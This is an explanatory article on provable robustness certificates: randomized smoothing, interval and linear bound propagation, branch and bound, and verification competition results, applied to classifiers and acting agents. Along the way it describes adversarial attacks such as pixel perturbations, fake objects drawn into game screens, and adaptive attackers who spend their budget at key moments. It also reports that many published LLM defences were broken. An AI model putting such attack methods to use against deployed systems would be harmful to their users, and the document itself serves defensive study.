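# Provable robustness guarantees for agents that take actions

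## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what changes when the system acts?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning system's output keeps some stated property under every disturbance up to a stated size. Researchers first developed these proofs for image classifiers, which assign labels such as "cat" or "stop sign" to pictures. Interest has since spread to systems that act, including game players, robot controllers, and language-model agents, which read documents and call software tools for a user. Researchers want proofs for all these systems because neural networks fail on inputs that look harmless, and testing has been a poor guide to how often an opponent can make them fail.

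### Adversarial examples and the defences that broke

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the use of such inputs an "evasion attack" and notes that researchers had demonstrated these attacks against spam filters by 2004. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

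They explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 100,000 pixel values, the score moves by 7, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can do well on noisy test images and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

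For years, researchers usually evaluated a defence by running the known attacks against it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed new attacks that succeeded against it every time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference, excluding those that came with proofs. Seven worked by hiding the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change the input. These defences did not remove the adversarial examples, and once the researchers had found ways to approximate the gradient, they defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. The other two defences trained the network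 on adversarial examples and held up better, though the stronger of them still reached only 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small colour images.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks bypassed more than fifty published defences. It also predicts fewer such re-tests for language models, because attacks on them cost more to run. Within the year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 recent language-model defences, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Images also remain a problem. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used techniques about a decade old to mislead commercial models that read both pictures and text.

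Athalye and colleagues point to an asymmetry behind this record. An attacker needs only one attack that works, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. No number of failed attacks can show that, since the next one may work differently. A proof can rule out every attack that fits its assumptions about the attacker.

### The certificate for a classifier

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x. A certificate at x with radius ε is a proof that

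for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars denote a measure of distance. The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. Because the formula covers every x′ in the region, the guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker searches, how much computing power they have, or whether they know the network's weights.

The formula covers only one input, so a second photograph needs its own certificate. It also doesn't imply that f(x) is correct, since a classifier that labels everything "cat" satisfies it at every radius. For this reason *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), defines certification relative to the true label. It also restates the problem as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the region, where the margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If this minimum is above zero for every rival,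 the label cannot change. An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum by finding a point in the region with a low margin, while a verification method gives a lower bound. The true minimum lies between the two.

The choice of distance decides which disturbances count. Carlini and Wagner describe three measures in common use for images. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. Take a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two ways of altering it:

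| Change to the image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten all 7,056 pixels by 1/255 | 7,056 | about 0.33 | about 0.004 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ certificate with radius 0.01 covers the faint brightening but not the single white pixel, while an ℓ0 certificate with a radius of one pixel does the reverse. A radius therefore means little without the threat model, which specifies what the adversary may change and by how much. The limit on the total change is called the perturbation budget.

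None of the three distances matches human perception well, and real attackers don't have to stay within a ball defined by any of them. Stickers on a road sign, which NIST lists among physically realizable attacks, change a few pixels by a lot. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that robustness inside such a ball is necessary but not sufficient for security, and that even this "toy" version of the problem remains largely unsolved.

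Certificates also differ in how reliable they are. A deterministic method is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. A probabilistic method draws random samples, and an unlucky draw can lead it to certify an input that it should have rejected. The user fixes the rate of such mistakes in advance, often at 0.1%, which gives a certificate with 99.9% confidence. This figure describes the reliability of the certification procedure and does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through. No attack within the radius changes the certified prediction if the certificate is correct, but if it is mistaken, an attacker may have an input that works every time.

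Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input and certifies the averaged system, which yields probabilistic certificates. Bound propagation yields deterministic certificates by pushing guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer. Either method may fail to certify an input that is robust. A complete method can determine whether any given input is robust, if it has enough time.

### The agent and its environment

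The usual mathematical model of an agent is the Markov decision process. In a simple example, a controller has to keep a cart from rolling off either end of a straight track four metres long.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here it is the cart's position p, between −2 and +2 metres, and its velocity v. The *action* a is a push to the right (+1) or to the left (−1), which the controller chooses ten times a second. The *transition* rule gives the next state from the current state and action:

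p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 v(t), and v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 a(t).

In general the rule may be random and give a probability for each possible next state. The *reward* is a number the agent collects at each step, here 1 for every step on the track and 0 once the cart has fallen off. The *horizon* is the length of an episode, here 200 steps or 20 seconds, so the total reward is at most 200. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. In modern systems the policy is often a neural network, with the same weakness to adversarial inputs as a classifier. The cart is a simplified version of Cartpole, a standard test task in which the cart must also balance a pole.

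A disturbance can enter this loop at several points. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test environments, separates these points as follows.

The **observation** may be wrong, as when the cart is at 1.9 metres but the sensor reads 1.8. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this case with a modified decision process and gives the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall. The GPS error changes only the agent's information about the true state, not the actual position of the car or the wall.

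The **action as carried out** may differ from the action the policy chose. For example, the controller commands a push of 1, but a worn motor delivers 0.9.

The **dynamics of the environment** may differ from those the designer assumed. If the track tilts, the wind starts to blow, or someone loads the cart with bricks, the transition rule above no longer holds exactly.

Gu and colleagues also allow for a corrupted reward signal, but that matters mainly while an agent is still learning from it. For a finished policy, the other entry points matter, and each needs its own bound. For example, a proof that the cart can tolerate sensor errors of up to 10 centimetres doesn't show that it can tolerate a weak motor.

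Most early attacks on agents altered the agent's observation. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method from the panda picture to networks that play Atari video games from the screen image. In many cases an ℓ∞ change of 0.001, which is lost when the image is stored in 8 bits, cut the agent's score by at least half. When the budget favoured large changes to a few pixels, the attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, later found that altering 0.01% of the input badly degraded play in Breakout.

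### What differs from classification

A classifier labels one picture, and the next picture does not depend on the answer. An agent's mistakes feed into its later inputs. Suppose the cart's controller pushes right at one step where it should have pushed left. Its velocity is then off by 0.2 metres per second. If every later push is the same as it would have been anyway, the cart is a full metre out of place after five seconds, which is half the distance from the middle of the track to the end. A good policy will notice the drift and correct it, so feedback can shrink an error as well as enlarge it. Either way, one cannot tell which from looking at the policy alone. The property worth proving belongs to the closed loop, the agent and its environment together. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, treat behaviour accordingly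 as a sequence of states, with safety as a condition on the whole sequence. For the cart, it would read:

for every allowed sequence of disturbances, and every step t up to 200, −2 ≤ p(t) ≤ 2.

The length of the sequence also affects statistical certificates. If a method certifies each of 200 steps separately with 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 20%. To keep that chance low, the designer has to set a much stricter error rate per step.

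An adaptive adversary also benefits from time, because it chooses each disturbance after seeing the earlier states, actions and noise, and can wait for a good moment. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the attacker one ℓ2 budget B for the entire episode, so the sum of the squared disturbances may not exceed B². If B is half a metre for the cart's position sensor, the attacker can shift all 200 readings by about 3.5 centimetres each, or shift a single reading by the full half metre. Kumar and colleagues observe that in Pong the obvious time to use the budget is when the ball is close to the paddle. A certificate that assumes the same small disturbance at every step does not cover an attack concentrated in one step or a few.

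What counts as a failure also changes when the system acts. A picture of a cat has a correct label, and any other label is an error. In the middle of the track, the cart can go either way and recover later, but near the right-hand end and still rolling right, it has to push left. A certificate that the action never changes would therefore be stricter than safety requires in most states. For an agent with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it would hardly ever hold, because almost any change in the input alters the output a little.

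So we cannot simply apply the classifier certificate to agents. Whether some version of it can work for them depends on three questions. The first is what to certify: the action at each step, the total reward, or a condition such as staying on the track. The second is whether anyone can compute the certificate. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of ordinary neural networks is already NP-complete for a single input, meaning that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and an agent adds hundreds of steps to that. The third is what the certificate excludes. On a track, a bound on sensor error reasonably describes what can go wrong. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers have no agreed counterpart to ε for language models, because the attacker may write any text.

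## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction?

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier that tolerates random noise into one with a guarantee against changes that an attacker chooses. A classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack, as the panda picture showed, so smoothing adds noise much larger than the attack. The attacker's small change then has little effect on the distribution of noisy pictures that the classifier receives, and we can calculate the size of that effect.

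*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer et al., 2018) gave the first proof. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database so that no one person's record affects the result much. The paper applies the same idea to pixels instead of people's records. If changing a few pixels barely affects the output probabilities, it cannot change a label that leads by a wide margin. The paper's bound was valid but looser than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tight bound for Gaussian noise, and most later work builds on it.

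### The procedure

Call the original network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The last term means that every pixel value receives its own random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

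1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label. (Reusing the first 100 would bias the count in favour of the guess.)
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that label, using a formula that gives too high a value with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

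Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Half the curve lies below 0 and 90% lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The radius is an ℓ2 distance and grows with the noise and with the agreement among the noisy copies.

### Where the radius comes from

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to a picture x of a cat. The noisy copies of the original picture form a round cloud of points centred on x, and those of the altered picture form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. Sampling has established only that the classifier f labels at least a share p of the first cloud "cat". The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest share of the second cloud that any classifier consistent with this fact could label "cat".

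In the worst case, the "cat" region lies where the first cloud is dense compared with the second. Neyman and Pearson proved the general rule in 1933, for statistical tests that tell two distributions apart. One ranks all points by the ratio of the two densities and fills the region from one end of the ranking until it holds the required share. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the density of the second at a point z, divided by that of the first, is

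exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack, so the worst "cat" region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension. For a share p of the first cloud to lie on the "cat" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, so the share on the "cat" side falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is 0.64, and an attack of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the noisy copies with the right label.

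Cohen and colleagues also showed that no one can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary is a counterexample to any stronger claim. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate. For example, they constructed a smoothed classifier whose label stays the same however far the input moves, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius for it.

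The full theorem uses the probabilities of the two leading labels, p₁ and p₂, to give a certified radius of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, this version can certify an input even when the leading label has less than half the votes. With vote shares of 45% and 20%, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simpler formula cannot certify any radius.

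### How many samples a radius takes

Even perfect agreement in a finite sample does not prove that p is 1. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because with any smaller probability such a run would happen less than a fraction α of the time. For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
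| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before. The table also gives the largest radius that each sample size can certify, however robust the classifier is. Disagreement among the copies reduces the radius too. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, which is less than 1,000 unanimous copies would give.

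Drawing this many samples makes certification slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, at 100,000 samples each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network, run once on a clean picture, is as fragile as before, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

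The operator also has to approximate g, because g is a majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues suggest taking a vote among as few as 100 copies and abstaining when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this method abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit abstention. An attack just inside the certified radius cannot change g's label, but it can lower the leading label's share to just over one half, where the vote will often abstain. A photo archive can then leave the picture unlabelled, but an agent in the middle of a task has to do something, even if only to stop. The certificate does not show that this fallback is safe.

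### The choice of σ

Since the radius is proportional to σ, more noise looks better. But more noise also hides the picture, and then the copies stop agreeing or agree on a wrong label. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the trade on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They kept the networks the same and changed only σ, with 10,000 copies per image. The figures are certified accuracies, meaning the percentage of test images that the system labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius:

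| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros appear because, with 10,000 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Raising the noise from the lowest level to the highest allows one image in twenty to be certified at radius 2, but lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 39 points.

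One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image. This is unsound without further conditions, because an attacker might move the image to a point where the system would have chosen a different σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and they checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. A second smoothed network picks σ, and sampling certifies that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error rates add up. The procedure takes about 60% more computing than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, a much harder set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the method reached 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0.

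### Teaching a network to cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images gives almost useless votes. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues compared networks trained with and without noisy images at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). Before any attack, the smoothed classifier was right on ImageNet 56.5% of the time with noisy training images and 0.4% without them. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 63.4% and 8.4%, the latter no better than guessing.

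Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy pictures. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it to remove the noise. The denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier, so the theorem applies to the pair without a new proof. This let them certify commercial image-recognition services that they could only query over the internet, although the certified accuracy was lower than for networks whose internals they could use to train the denoiser.

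In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to predict the noise in a corrupted picture, and they generate pictures by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps. For smoothing, one picks the step whose noise level matches σ and subtracts all the predicted noise at once, because going through the steps one by one would take longer and let errors build up.

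The denoiser's weak point is its prediction of the noise. If the noise was σ times a random pattern, the cleaned picture equals the original plus σ × (actual pattern − predicted pattern), so the same prediction error changes the picture more at high σ. The classifier can then receive a clean-looking picture of the wrong thing. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, address this by searching during training for noise patterns that mislead the classifier after denoising, and training the classifier on them. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, drop the separate denoiser. They train one network to form similar internal representations of the same picture at neighbouring noise levels, and then to classify noisy pictures in a single pass. Their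 basic model certifies an ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies in 6 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for the diffusion denoiser on the same hardware.

### How much smoothing can certify now

The table compares certified accuracies from these two papers with the 2019 results, which are included only for historical context. Each entry uses the best σ or model reported for that radius.

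| | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61 | 43 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 39.2 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

The progress is real, but the highest ImageNet figures are the least certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, compared with 500 for Lei and colleagues, so their 74% could be off by nearly 9 points either way from the choice of pictures alone. Comparisons across papers are also rough. For SmoothAdv, a training method from 2019, Hedayatnia and colleagues list 74.9% and 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.25 and 0.5, while Lei and colleagues list 68% and 54%. The higher figures would still beat both newer methods.

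Lin and colleagues report much higher numbers for their faster method, including 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. But the method replaces most of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network around each picture, so it bounds the votes of the approximation. The theorem requires a bound on the votes of the real network, so these figures aren't comparable with the others.

Some papers instead report the average certified radius, which can mislead because it is easier to inflate than accuracy at a stated radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average radius, and that gains on easy images dominate the average.

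An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 can change 100 pixel values by 25 of the 255 brightness levels each. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values, and changing every one by a single level, roughly what the panda attack did, has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 56% of their pictures at that radius, and Lei and colleagues certify 40%. So the best smoothed classifiers still have no certificate against a change that nobody can see for a large share of ordinary photographs.

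### Why it appeals to people who study agents

The theorem assumes almost nothing about f, which may be a network of any size or design and may itself behave randomly. The certifier only needs to run f on noisy inputs and record its answers, without access to its weights. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, since the certificate depends on the classifier only through the probability p. Kumar and colleagues chose smoothing for game-playing agents for a similar reason, because it needs no assumptions about the policy or how the environment works.

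The method applies directly to a single decision, because at each step the cart's controller is a classifier with two labels, left and right. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the position reading, and the controller pushes left on all of 1,000 noisy readings. Then, with 99.9% confidence, the smoothed controller pushes left whenever the sensor error is below 24.6 centimetres. This holds for any type of controller, but the certificate is useful only if the controller still drives well on noisy readings, so the controller may need the same kind of training as the image networks.

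Certifying a whole episode is harder because an adaptive adversary can react to the noise at earlier steps. The derivation compares two clouds of noisy inputs with the same round shape, and the adversary's reactions distort the second one. Kumar and colleagues had to prove a new version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for this case. Language-model agents also need a different kind of randomness for smoothing, because one cannot add Gaussian noise to the words of an email.

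## How do bound propagation and verification certify a network?

Bound propagation certifies the network itself, without adding noise or taking a vote. A verifier takes the network's weights and a region of inputs, and computes bounds on the output that hold for every input in that region. The certificate has no error rate, but the verifier has to account for every operation in the network.

Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies a ReLU to each one. Weighted sums are easy to bound, and most of the difficulty comes from the change in the ReLU's slope at 0.

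### Intervals

Suppose that a network with two neurons steers the cart. Let x be the error in its position reading, in units of 10 centimetres, and allow errors of up to 2 units either way. At the cart's present position the network computes

z₁ = x + 1, z₂ = x, y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.4,

and the controller pushes left if y is above 0. The property to prove is that it pushes left for every x from −2 to 2. A network this small can be solved by hand: y is 0.4 for x below −1, climbs to 1.4 at x = 0 and stays there. So the property holds, and the true minimum is 0.4.

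Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the network's computation. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two limits.

1. z₁ lies between −1 and 3, and z₂ between −2 and 2.
2. After ReLU, the first neuron lies between 0 and 3, and the second between 0 and 2.
3. The lowest possible y is 0 − 2 + 0.4 = −1.6, and the highest is 3 − 0 + 0.4 = 3.4.

These limits are sound because they contain every value that y can take, but the proof fails because −1.6 is below zero. For y to equal −1.6, the first neuron would have to output 0, which requires x to be −1 or less, while the second outputs 2, which requires x = 2. Interval bounds allow this impossible combination because they ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, the excess width from each layer carries into the next, and the limits often become too wide to prove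 anything, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*.

### Lines instead of intervals

CROWN and related methods bound each neuron by straight lines in x. A weighted sum of lines is again a line, so nothing is lost there. A ReLU needs an approximation only if its input can be either positive or negative, in which case the neuron is called unstable. If the input z of an unstable neuron runs from l to u, then

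αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the kink.

To bound y from below, we need a lower line for the first neuron and an upper line for the second, because the network subtracts the second. The upper line is 0.5x + 1. For the lower line, a common rule picks the slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. Here that is 1, which gives x + 1. Then

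y ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 1) + 0.4 = 0.5x + 0.4.

The minimum is −0.6, at x = −2. This is one unit tighter than the interval bound because the x terms in the two lines partly cancel.

In a larger network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its bounding lines until it has a linear function of the input that lies below the network's output everywhere in the region. If each input coordinate can move by up to ε, the minimum of this function is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, the same sum used in the panda attack.

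The slope of 1 was a rule of thumb. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes −0.1 for every x. α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to adjust all the slopes together and raise the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the search stops. Le and colleagues note that each round of adjustment requires another full backward pass.

### Branch and bound

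The bound of −0.1 still falls short, and no choice of slope can improve it. The remaining error comes from the kinks, so the next step is to split the problem at one of them. Take the second neuron:

- If z₂ is at least 0, then x lies between 0 and 2. Both neurons are now active throughout, and y is exactly 1.4.
- If z₂ is at most 0, the second neuron outputs 0. A slope of 0 for the first neuron gives y ≥ 0.4.

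Both cases are above zero, which proves the property.

| Method | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.6 |
| Lines, slope chosen by rule | −0.6 |
| Lines, best slope | −0.1 |
| Lines, after one split | 0.4 |
| True minimum | 0.4 |

Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. It bounds a case, discards it if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits it on another unstable neuron. It stops when no cases remain or it finds a counterexample. Once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, so the method is complete. With k unstable neurons there may be 2^k cases, so the method is practical for large k only if it discards most of them early.

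In the example, a split simply cut the range of x. With thousands of inputs, the boundary where a neuron switches on runs through the region at a slant, which makes it harder to minimise over each piece. α,β-CROWN handles this by adding a term weighted by β to the bound. Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron instead and, in the case z₁ ≥ 0, still minimises over the whole range from −2 to 2. The bound 0.5x + 0.4 has its minimum of −0.6 at x = −2, but z₁ is negative there, so that point does not belong to this case. Since z₁ is never negative in this case, subtracting βz₁ for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound, which therefore stays valid. With β = 0.5, the bound becomes 0.5x + 0.4 − 0.5(x + 1) = −0.1 for every x, so the minimum rises from −0.6 to −0.1. α,β-CROWN gives each split its own β and tunes these along with the slopes.

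Controllers often have only a few inputs, so it can be better to split the input region itself. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on verifying controllers, describes using graphics processors to bound tens of thousands of subregions at once.

### Training a network for the verifier

Unlike ordinary training, certified training optimises a network to be easy to verify, usually by computing a bound during training and penalising the network when the bound is poor. The network then learns weights for which even bounds that take little compute are fairly tight.

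Other methods limit the network's sensitivity directly. Le and colleagues worked with a network that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals, and penalised its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Their upper estimate of this constant fell from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified limit on the average pixel error fell to 0.08. It had been above 1, which rules out no possible error because brightness runs from 0 to 1.

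For image classifiers, the best recent figures come with a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen contributed to this year's verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Kaulen trained six networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Budgets are ℓ∞ distances, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Four of the six networks:

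| Images and budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, so these runs don't establish which of the networks in the first two rows is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every timed-out image were robust, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the normal network.

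Smoothing does about as well at the smaller budget. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, so a smoothing certificate with radius 0.5 covers it. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% at that radius. However, smoothing needs thousands of runs per picture, while the network in the first row needs only one once it has been verified.

### How large a network can be verified

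VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, gives all verifiers the same problems on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and the others are scaled to match. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in July 2026, when the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems:

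| Tool | Score, of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic competition entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without ever splitting a case into subcases. It found most of the counterexamples but barely a quarter as many proofs as the winner. The lack of splitting may not explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

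Vibecheck was new this year. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came within 3% of a tool that several universities have developed over many years. It combines mostly known techniques, including optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether these tools can verify it. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. Another has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers in the input can vary. The competition's two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each, in two or three layers. They classify CIFAR-10 pictures with about 60% accuracy, and the allowed perturbation is 1/255, or one brightness level. The benchmark's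 designers shrank the models and replaced a standard component to make verification feasible.

Transformers are hard to verify because attention, the operation that lets each part of the input draw on the others, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) identify these products as a main obstacle in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The graph of a product is a curved surface, and a verifier has to enclose it between two planes, as CROWN encloses a ReLU between two lines. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) makes the planes adjustable, much as α-CROWN does with slopes, and proves many cases that earlier methods could not. Its advantage over those methods grows with network depth.

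Language models are far larger transformers, and the competition covers them indirectly. In its safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. One version detects people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects requests for medical advice. The verifier checks a box containing the lists for a sentence and its generated rewordings. Only the small network is verified, so a rewording whose list falls outside the box has no certificate.

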